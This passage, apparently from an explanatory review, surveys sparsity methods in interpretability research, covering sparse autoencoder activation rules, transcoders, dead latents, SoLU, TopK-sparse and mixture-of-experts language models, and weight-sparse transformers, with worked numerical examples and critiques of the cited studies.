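|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2) | 4 | 0 |
| Soft threshold of 0.5 | (2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0) | 3 | 0.79 |
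| TopK, *K* = 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK, *K* = 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0) | 3 | 0.04 |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 0.8 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0) | 3 | 0.04 |

The soft threshold keeps three latents, but its error is almost the same as that of TopK with two, because shrinkage accounts for 0.75 of its 0.79 error. BatchTopK can keep the 0.9 because the other token uses only one latent, so the average is still two per token. If the other token had the pre-activations (2.0, 1.5, 1.3, 0), BatchTopK would keep only the 3.0 from the first token.

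It is hard to say which rule is best, since each team found that its own performed slightly better. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK or JumpReLU. But when they inserted the reconstructions into Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at *K* = 16, the lowest value they tried.

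The more practical difference is which settings the researcher has to choose. TopK and BatchTopK need a value for *K*, while JumpReLU needs *λ* and the width of the window. Reaching a particular L0 with JumpReLU can take several training runs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by penalising the squared distance between L0 and a target value. No method finds the right L0 by itself, and a poor choice can distort the latents.

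### One pass or a search

The soft threshold is the exact solution of the L1 problem only if the dictionary is orthonormal. An SAE with more latents than dimensions cannot have an orthonormal dictionary, because at most *d* directions in *d* dimensions can be at right angles to each other. When directions overlap, the best activation for one latent depends on which others are active.

Finding the sparsest code for a vector means searching over sets of latents. With 65,536 latents and 50 active, there are about 10¹⁷⁶ possible sets. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Practical methods approximate the answer. Matching pursuit picks the direction that best matches the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. ISTA minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty through repeated shrinkage steps. If few latents are active and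 the directions overlap little, matching pursuit and L1 minimisation provably find the sparsest code.

Repeating the thresholding step can remove false positives. Take two directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5, an input equal to the first direction, and a soft threshold of 0.3. The dot products with the input are (1, 0.5), so the first step gives activations of (0.7, 0.2), and the second latent is active although its feature is absent. ISTA then subtracts the reconstruction from the input, adds the dot products of the remainder to the current activations, and applies the threshold again. This gives (0.6, 0) and then (0.7, 0), which further steps don't change. The second latent becomes inactive because the first already accounts for the overlap, but shrinkage still leaves the first activation at 0.7 instead of 1.

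A ReLU SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder computes only the first of these steps. Training can improve on this because the encoder may learn different weights, but only up to a point. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that if a layer stores more features than it has dimensions and two or more can be active at once, no encoder with one linear map and a simple non-linearity can recover every sparse code, even where a search could. The pre-activations are all weighted sums of the same *d* numbers, so they cannot vary independently, and applying a function to each one separately cannot fully correct for this. The difference between the encoder's code and the best one is called the amortisation gap. The proof covers all possible sparse combinations of features, so the gap may be smaller for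 those that occur in text.

O'Neill and colleagues compared iterative sparse coding with an SAE on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. When both the directions and the codes had to be learned, sparse coding matched the true features more than 10% better than the SAE, measured by the correlation between true and recovered values.

O'Neill and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Small were less clear. They compared an SAE, an encoder with an additional hidden layer, and an iterative method that took 100 steps for each batch, all with 16,896 latents. The iterative method had a higher reconstruction error than the SAE (0.070 against 0.061 of the variance), but used about half as many latents per token when tiny values were ignored. A language model's descriptions of the latents predicted their activity about equally well for these two methods,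 with a median score of about 0.6. The encoder with the hidden layer scored 0.83 and had the lowest error, 0.055. The researchers had not optimised the iterative method for this scale and did not test TopK or JumpReLU, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much search could improve current SAEs.

There is also an argument for keeping the encoder simple. The next layer of the language model cannot run a search, so a more powerful encoder might extract features that the model cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this restriction too strict, because many attention and MLP layers produce the activations. Their scores show that a stronger encoder can find latents that are easier to describe, but they don't measure whether GPT-2 uses those latents.

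### Transcoders

An SAE describes a vector but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but its target is different. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

*L* = ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *fᵢ*

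where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output. An SAE trained on the same layer's output would receive that output as its input and only have to rebuild it. The transcoder has to imitate the calculation in between with a wider layer in which few units are active.

This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. Between two SAE latents on either side of an MLP layer lie thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. If transcoders replace the MLP layers, the direct contribution of an earlier latent *i* to the pre-activation of a later latent *j* at the same token is

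*fᵢ* × (*dᵢ* · *eⱼ*)

where *dᵢ* is the earlier latent's column in its decoder and *eⱼ* is the later latent's row in its encoder. Only *fᵢ* depends on the input. The dot product is fixed after training and can be read from the weights. In the same way, the dot products of a latent's encoder row with the stored vectors of all tokens show which tokens would activate it directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames.

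Dunefsky and colleagues also looked for patterns in the text that activated each of 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. When they replaced an MLP layer with its transcoder, the model's predictions were at least as good as with an SAE of similar sparsity. However, a transcoder can match a layer's output while computing it differently, so a circuit built from its latents is a hypothesis about the original network.

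Transcoders have two common extensions. A skip transcoder adds a linear map directly from the input to the output, so the latents only need to represent what a linear map cannot. A cross-layer transcoder takes the inputs of many MLP layers and predicts all their outputs, and each latent can contribute to several layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies the TopK rule to the latents of all layers together, so some layers can have more active latents than others.

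### Dead latents

Under all of these rules, a latent that stays below the threshold contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training on the reconstruction error does not change its weights. If no input activates it, it may stay inactive for the rest of training. Researchers typically call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They also cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents remained alive.

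The first remedy was resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new random directions. Gao and colleagues use two other measures. They start training with each latent's encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder column, so that an input containing the direction activates the latent. They also add an auxiliary loss. At each step, the SAE first computes the error *x* − *x*′ left by the ordinary latents. It then selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512, and uses them to predict that error:

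*L*′ = ‖(*x* − *x*′) − *Dg*‖²

Here *g* contains only the activations of the selected dead latents. These latents receive a gradient and move towards directions that the rest of the dictionary doesn't capture, until some activate strongly enough to pass the normal threshold. The auxiliary loss has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to training compute. With both measures, 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

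The auxiliary loss works less well when very few latents may be active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, found more dead latents at an L0 of 15 even with this loss. Most of them still activated, but so rarely that they counted as dead.

Dead units can also make an ordinary network look sparse when it is in effect a smaller, dense one.

### Sparsity without a penalty

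A ReLU produces zeros without any sparsity penalty. If a neuron's pre-activations follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it is off for half of the inputs. Training can make it sparser by lowering its bias. With a bias 1.64 standard deviations below zero, the neuron is on for only 5% of inputs. An activation function can also make neurons compete, as SoLU does.

Training with noise favors lower offsets. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons to reconstruct images from copies with random noise added. An active neuron passes the noise on to the output, while a neuron whose input is far below zero blocks it. The expected error is therefore lowest if neurons stay off by default and their inputs rise well above zero when needed.

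In a network with 10,000 neurons, the share of active neurons fell as Bricken and colleagues added more noise, and no neurons died. When the network trained directly on pixels, many neurons learned edge detectors much like those that Olshausen and Field obtained with an explicit penalty. The activations stayed sparse after they removed the noise, with no lasting loss of performance except at the highest noise levels. These experiments used small image datasets, so they do not show that noise would have the same effect in a large language model.

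### Methods in use in 2026

Researchers now use several of these rules. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. *Gemma Scope 2* contains JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose JumpReLU for the Qwen3 SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. *Qwen-Scope* uses plain TopK with the auxiliary loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout.

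Many SAEs combine one of these rules with Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the input without the rest. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts and the later ones to add detail. Gemma Scope 2 combines Matryoshka training with JumpReLU. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen3-8B.

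## What changes when a network is trained with few active neurons?

Researchers can also build a sparsity rule into a language model's own MLP layers and train the model with it from the start. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a rule that discourages features from sharing neurons should make the neurons easier to interpret, but it should also make the model worse at predicting text unless the layer gets more neurons.

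### SoLU

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the GeLU in transformers of up to 50 billion parameters. The GeLU multiplies each pre-activation by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that pre-activation alone. Their replacement, SoLU, takes the multipliers from a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *xᵢ* · exp(*xᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*xⱼ*)

The multipliers add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input leaves little for the others.

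| Pre-activations | After SoLU (approximately) |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

A feature on a single neuron keeps almost all of its size, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it. Training should therefore favour features that line up with neurons.

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues recovered it by adding LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, after SoLU. Each model then performed like an ordinary one 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

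Unfortunately, LayerNorm also undoes much of the suppression. Apart from a learned scale and offset, it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(*v*) = (*v* − mean(*v*)) / sd(*v*)

Let *s* be the sum Σⱼ exp(*xⱼ*), which is a single number for each token, and let *vᵢ* = *xᵢ* exp(*xᵢ*). Then SoLU(*x*) = *v*/*s*. Dividing every entry by *s* also divides the mean and the standard deviation by *s*, so

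LN(*v*/*s*) = (*v*/*s* − mean(*v*)/*s*) / (sd(*v*)/*s*) = LN(*v*)

LayerNorm cancels the sum *s*, so the model computes exactly what it would if each neuron applied *x* exp(*x*) to its own input. The softmax changes only the activations that enter LayerNorm, which are the ones Elhage and colleagues examined.

For example, SoLU reduces (1, 1, 0, 0), a feature spread over two of four neurons, to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but LayerNorm turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1). The concentrated feature (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and then (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6). Its largest entry is about ten times the spread feature's before LayerNorm, but less than twice it afterwards. The exponential still matters when a concentrated and a spread feature occur together, as in (4, 1, 1, 0). The result is roughly (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6), and the spread feature almost disappears. Elhage and colleagues suspect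 that the trained models contain two tiers of features. Features that line up with neurons dominate when they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present.

To test how interpretable the neurons were, evaluators, including some of the researchers, read about 20 passages on which a neuron was highly active, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, evaluators found a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. Evaluators examined 60 neurons from each model, so the gap at 64 layers is about five neurons and could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the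 SoLU and ordinary models, which suggests that SoLU accounts for only part of the gain.

Many of the neurons looked easy to interpret. One responded to text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and made the model more likely to predict more base64. Another responded to the word "die" only when the text was in German. SoLU helped most in the first layers, where the researchers had made almost no progress with ordinary models.

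The blinded test covered only strong activations, however. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the algebra. Features spread over several neurons can survive as activations too small to notice before LayerNorm, so someone who looked only at that stage might wrongly conclude that they understood the whole layer. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the blinded test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is not.

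"Softmax Linear Units" presents the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came with the addition of LayerNorm, which let features share neurons again. But the researchers had originally added LayerNorm because they thought it would make training easier, and easier training may explain some of the recovery.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

TopK leaves less room for hidden features than SoLU, because it sets all but the *K* largest activations to exactly zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) applied this rule to every MLP layer of small language models. They trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and five settings of *K* (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). Each model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 entries, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection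 of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. They resampled dead neurons during training, as others do with the dead latents of SAEs.

Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight are active for each token. They scored neurons much as Heap and colleagues scored latents. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron and then used the description to sort 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The score is the share it sorted correctly, averaged over 100 random neurons. Guessing gives 0.5.

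| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Most of the gain comes from the sparsity. Making the dense layer eight times as wide raised the score by 0.06, and keeping that width but allowing only eight neurons to be active at a time raised it by another 0.20. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons of the sparse model by hand, and each responded to something recognisable, such as verbs of planning, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

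The test is easier than labeling running text because half of its passages activate the neuron, whereas in running text an average neuron is active on one token in a thousand. A description that wrongly matched 1% of the other tokens would do very well on the test but produce about ten false alarms for every correct match in running text. The intervals account only for the variation from choosing 100 neurons from each model. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the experiment does not show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training with a different one.

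The dense models learned from the same stories, so the stories' simplicity cannot explain the difference, but it may affect whether the result carries over to other models. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model lacks abstract reasoning and world knowledge, and that its neurons represent surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions. With SoLU, the gain shrank in the largest model, perhaps because its neurons represented more sophisticated concepts that a person could not recognise in two minutes.

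### Small circuits

If each neuron has one meaning, a few of them might be enough to explain a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which it assigned a probability of 0.98 to "eat". They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one changed this probability, and then searched for a small circuit using two measures:

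faithfulness = *P*(circuit alone) / *P*(full model)

completeness = *P*(circuit removed) / *P*(full model)

They compute faithfulness by setting all neurons outside the circuit to zero, and completeness by setting the circuit's own neurons to zero. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

With eight active neurons in each of five layers, the ten words of the prompt can produce about 400 activations. A circuit of 11 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.96, and removing it reduced the probability of "eat" to a fifth. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. Some neurons in the circuit respond to single words of the prompt, one represents hunger, and others in later layers promote verbs or "eat" itself. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely.

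Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search for 15 more prompts. Of the 16 in total, 15 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with at most 50 neurons. The median was 12 neurons, and the range was from three for "mirror" to 49 for "door". When they removed the three neurons for "mirror", the model still gave the word 90% of its original probability, so other neurons must be able to produce the same prediction. They report no circuits for their dense models, so it is hard to tell how much of the circuits' small size is due to sparsity and how much to predictable stories.

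### The price in neurons

The 35 models also show what sparsity costs in this setting. If *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the final loss roughly follows

*L* = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this, *M* has to grow by a factor of about 2.3, because 2.3^0.038 is also about 1.03. Taking opposite ends of the exponents' 95% intervals gives factors from 1.9 to 3.0.

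This factor compares two models that are both sparse. The difference from a dense model is larger, because the main sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Wider layers are also harder to use fully. With 16,384 neurons and eight active, 23% were dead at the end of training, compared with 3.5% in the main model. Korznikov and colleagues are still optimistic about widening layers, because mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of each layer for a token, already have much wider layers without a matching increase in computation.

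### What happens when the sparse layer is compressed

Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to study the reverse process, replacing a sparse layer with a smaller dense one. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to give the same output as the model's middle layer, which has 8,192 sparse neurons, for the same input. The normalised squared error was 0.078. They then measured each dense neuron's average activation when a given sparse neuron was active.

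For a typical sparse neuron, about 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's share. One dense neuron combined a sparse neuron that helps predict body parts after "own" with others that predict verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". A dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the neurons.

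Superposition predicts this pattern, and here it appears in a layer that learned from real text instead of artificial features. The two counts are not independent, because if 8,192 sparse neurons have about 20 links each, the 1,024 dense neurons must have about 160 each. The main finding is that each sparse neuron is linked to only about 20 dense ones, when the compressed layer could have spread it over hundreds. That number is approximate, because seven other sparse neurons are active at the same time and some of the 20 may be responding to those.

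The same problem also affects the finding that sparse neurons that are often active together map to similar sets of dense neurons. Their averages partly come from the same tokens, so some similarity would appear even if the dense layer represented them with separate neurons. The experiment also shows only what happens when a dense layer imitates a sparse one, and ordinary language models may acquire their polysemantic neurons differently.

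### Concentrated without being sparse

A sparsity rule can change a network even if it applies only during training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) added small learned components that scored each neuron and attention unit and kept only the top *k*. During training, the model processed every text twice, once with everything outside the top *k* switched off and once without this restriction. The loss was the sum of the two prediction errors. After training, the researchers removed the extra components, leaving an ordinary transformer.

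Ferrao and colleagues compute the output by keeping only the *k* highest-scoring units, but they compute the gradients with a smooth substitute for this all-or-nothing choice, a softmax of (*xᵢ* − *γ*)/*T*. Here *xᵢ* is a unit's score, *γ* is the midpoint between the *k*-th highest score and the next one, and *T* is the difference between those two scores.

Researchers trained ordinary and self-ablating models, each with eight layers and 3.6 million parameters, on TinyStories. They then searched each model for the connections it needs to work out who receives something in a sentence. The ordinary model needed 79 connections, and the best self-ablating models needed 30. SAEs trained on the self-ablating models used 4.0 to 5.5 latents per token, compared with 7.2 for the ordinary model, and preserved the model's predictions slightly better. The researchers also tested how well a language model's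 descriptions of neurons predicted their activity. In the one self-ablating model they tested, the average correlation was a little higher, at 0.46 compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model.

Yet the models were less sparse by the researchers' own measure, an L1 norm, which rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. An L1 norm, unlike L0, depends on how large the activations are. For example, the activations (5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have a higher L1 norm than (1, 1, 1, 1), 5.6 instead of 4, even though over 99% of their squared length is in one entry. So a model that relies on a few strong units can be easier to trace even if its L1 norm is higher.

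The training method makes this outcome plausible. The top *k* units must predict the text on their own, so the important information moves into them. But the loss doesn't require the other units to be inactive once the restriction is removed, and researchers examine the unrestricted version. Ferrao and colleagues also describe the L1 norm inconsistently, once as a measure of activations and once as a measure of weights. Either norm could rise even if fewer neurons were active, so it is premature to conclude that the models became more interpretable while becoming less sparse.

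The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers tested only one task, and a stricter limit did not reliably give smaller circuits. When each layer kept its own top units, the circuits had 36, 30, 54 and 36 connections for *k* = 8, 4, 2 and 1. Perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 5.7 to between 6.5 and 7.0.

### Larger models

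In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) tried TopK on ordinary web text, with models of up to 24 layers and 20 billion tokens of training data. They applied it to the output of every layer except the last two, so only 64 of the residual stream's 2,048 entries are non-zero. To make training easier, they phased in the limit over the first fifth of the training steps.

TopK gives this residual stream a privileged basis, so Takahashi and colleagues could follow a single coordinate through the network. Early in training, coordinate 894 responded to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later it responded in nearly all layers. Individual coordinates were also more selective in the sparse models than in the ordinary one. In the first layers of the ordinary model, a typical coordinate's activity was spread as widely as if about 12,000 of the 32,000 possible tokens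 shared it equally. In the sparse models, the equivalent number was between 400 and 1,100.

Some of this selectivity is automatic, because a coordinate active on an average of 3% of tokens cannot respond to everything. Changing the coordinates' activations provides better evidence. When the researchers increased the activation of a coordinate that responded to numbers, the model wrote mostly number words, although the text no longer made sense.

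The cost was considerable:

| Model (24 layers) | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, width 1,024 | 11.76 | 56% | 32% | 32% |
| Dense, width 2,048 | 9.33 | 64% | 37% | 39% |
| TopK, width 2,048 | 11.63 | 33% | 28% | 35% |

The sparse model matches a dense one of half its width in perplexity, a measure of average prediction error. But on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scores far below even that narrower dense model. Guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Easy and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the limit on active neurons does not materially harm performance, but a model can evidently lose a lot of ability without this showing in its average prediction error.

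Limiting the residual stream is especially restrictive, because everything one layer passes to the next has to fit into 64 numbers. If only the MLP neurons are sparse, the residual stream can remain dense. In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in which about 1,106 of the 13,824 neurons in each layer (8%) are active. Trained on the same data as the original, it came close to it on standard benchmarks.

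Their method uses about half of the residual stream's entries to decide which neurons are active, and the rest to determine how much each active neuron contributes. A neuron is active if its score is more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the layer's average. The details of the method seem to matter, because the training loss was clearly higher when You and colleagues simply switched the original design to ReLU or applied TopK. They were surprised that splitting the input improved the model's quality as well as its speed.

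Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, obtained even sparser layers with a simpler method. They used ReLU and added a mild L1 penalty on the MLP activations to the training loss. In models with billions of parameters, more than 99% of the activations were zero, with a negligible effect on benchmark performance. Cetin and colleagues evaluated their models on benchmark tasks, while You and colleagues compared training losses after a sixth of the usual training, which may explain why this result appears to conflict with the one for ReLU in Gemma 2. Cetin and colleagues also accept that smoother functions have a small but consistent advantage over ReLU.

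Both teams wanted faster models, and sparsity made their models faster when they used special software. Cetin and colleagues report speed gains of up to about 20%. The two teams' results suggest that sparse MLP layers need not make a model much worse at this scale, but they don't suggest that a person could interpret those layers. The sparse version of Gemma 2 has 1,106 active neurons in each of its 26 layers, or almost 29,000 for every token, while the main model of Korznikov and colleagues uses 40. Cetin and colleagues' models have fewer active neurons on average, but some tokens activate orders of magnitude more than the average.

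A model can also be interpretable in only one place. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a transformer whose final hidden state passes through a layer of concepts before it reaches the output. The model rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of concept vectors, so a user can see which concepts contributed to a prediction and change them. The earlier layers work as they do in any other transformer, and it is just as hard to trace how they arrive at the concepts.

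## Does switching off experts or weights have the same effect?

A TopK layer selects its active neurons individually. Many large language models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which switch whole groups of neurons on or off. They divide each MLP layer into many smaller MLPs, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. A third approach sets most of the weights to zero instead of the activations. If zeros alone made a network easier to interpret, all three approaches should help.

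### Experts as blocks of neurons

An MoE layer contains a router, a matrix that computes a score for each expert from the token's vector *x*. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

*y* = Σᵢ *gᵢEᵢ*(*x*)

Here *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *gᵢ* is a weight based on that expert's score, with *gᵢ* equal to zero for every expert the router does not select. The layer therefore behaves like one wide MLP layer in which whole blocks of neurons are zero. For example, each layer of the open model OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each and runs eight of them for each token, so at most 8,192 of its 65,536 neurons are active at a time.

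The router has far fewer options than TopK. It can choose among about 4.4 billion sets of eight experts, so specifying its choice takes 32 bits, while specifying 8,192 individually chosen neurons would take about 35,600 bits. All the neurons within a selected expert can be active.

Routing could still reduce superposition, because features in different experts do not interfere if only one expert runs at a time. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by giving Elhage and colleagues' toy model several experts. Each expert *e* has its own matrix *Wᵉ*, which squeezes the list of features into *m* numbers, and a router selects *k* experts for each input. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension:

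(1/*k*) Σₑ *pₑ*‖*Wᵉ*‖²/*m*

where *pₑ* is how often the router selects expert *e*, and ‖*Wᵉ*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of its matrix. A fully stored feature has a column of length about 1, so this sum roughly counts the features in the expert. A result above 1 means superposition.

All the models in the main comparison had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell towards one as Chaudhari and colleagues divided the dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. Part of this trend may come from the measure, because the paper also describes *pₑ* as the expert's average router weight. Those weights add up to 1 instead of *k*, so dividing by *k* would cut the result for the 20-expert model to a fifth, whatever the model had learned, because its *k* is 5. The 4-expert model avoids this problem because its *k* is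 1, and it still had less superposition than the dense model.

A model can have less superposition because it represents fewer features. In a smaller example with six dimensions, the dense model stored ten features and the MoE model eight. In the main comparison, the dense model also reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore go beyond their results when they suggest that MoE models may be more interpretable without performing worse.

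They also found that the sharp phase changes of the original toy model disappeared with more than one expert, but superposition remained within experts. In a version with ten experts of ten dimensions each, 46% of experts had no feature with its own dimension. Using a separate expert for every combination of features could avoid overlap completely, but 100 features with three active at a time would require 161,700 experts.

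### Neurons in real experts

Even when features have perpendicular directions, each can be spread over several neurons, so the toy model does not show whether neurons become easier to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested this in six MoE models and six dense ones. They chose 58 concepts, such as verbs, fractions in LaTeX and loops in program code, and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half of them examples of the concept. They then picked the *k* neurons whose average activation differed most between the two halves and trained a linear probe on only those neurons. If a concept has its own neuron, a probe with *k* = 1 should work about as well as one with *k* = 64.

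In the MoE models, single neurons often came close to the best possible F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of real examples it finds. Single neurons in the dense models scored much lower. OLMoE-1B-7B scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total but uses seven times as many for each token. Among the MoE models, Mixtral, which runs two of its eight experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128.

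However, the design favours MoE models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer of a dense model, but from any expert in any layer of an MoE model, so OLMoE had 1,024 chances and OLMo-7B had only 32. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, which can upset the balance between examples and non-examples. If 90% of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 0.95. High scores may therefore partly reflect the router's sorting, which accounts for much of the selectivity of experts.

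Routing does not explain all the differences in activity between domains, though. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks neurons by their activity on text from different domains. The most active neurons differ greatly between domains, even within experts that the domains share. If only routing depended on the domain, the ranking within each expert would be the same for every domain.

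Researchers disagree about whether an expert has a single role. Herbst and colleagues asked a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the passages in which each added most to the residual stream. For most experts, another model could use the description to recognise new such passages with an F1 above 0.8. Yet Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, describe individual experts as polysemantic. Both views can be right, because an expert may have one clear role in the passages where it contributes most and several others in the rest of the tokens it processes, as SoLU neurons did.

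Ye and colleagues found clearer groups by following tokens through several layers. For example, "overseas" and two Chinese words with a similar meaning had the same sequence of top-scoring experts across nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. Each layer has 32 experts, which gives about 35 trillion possible sequences, so this match is very specific. A sequence can therefore have a clear meaning even if none of its experts does.

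### Training with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while limiting the connections between units. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix, gradually lowering the number until about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also set a mild limit on activations, keeping the largest quarter at each point where a layer reads from the residual stream, computes or writes to it. With so few weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so a concept spread over many neurons uses up connections needed elsewhere in the model.

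To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it with all other nodes fixed at their average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate. An edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with similar overall loss.

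One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. The first MLP layer has one neuron that is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide which earlier token to copy from, so the last token copies from the opening mark.
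3. The head copies the second neuron's signal. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The second neuron stores two features as opposite signs, like the pair that shared one dimension in the toy example. This sharing causes no errors because a token cannot open a string with both marks. The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges in all, so most of their connections are not used for the task.

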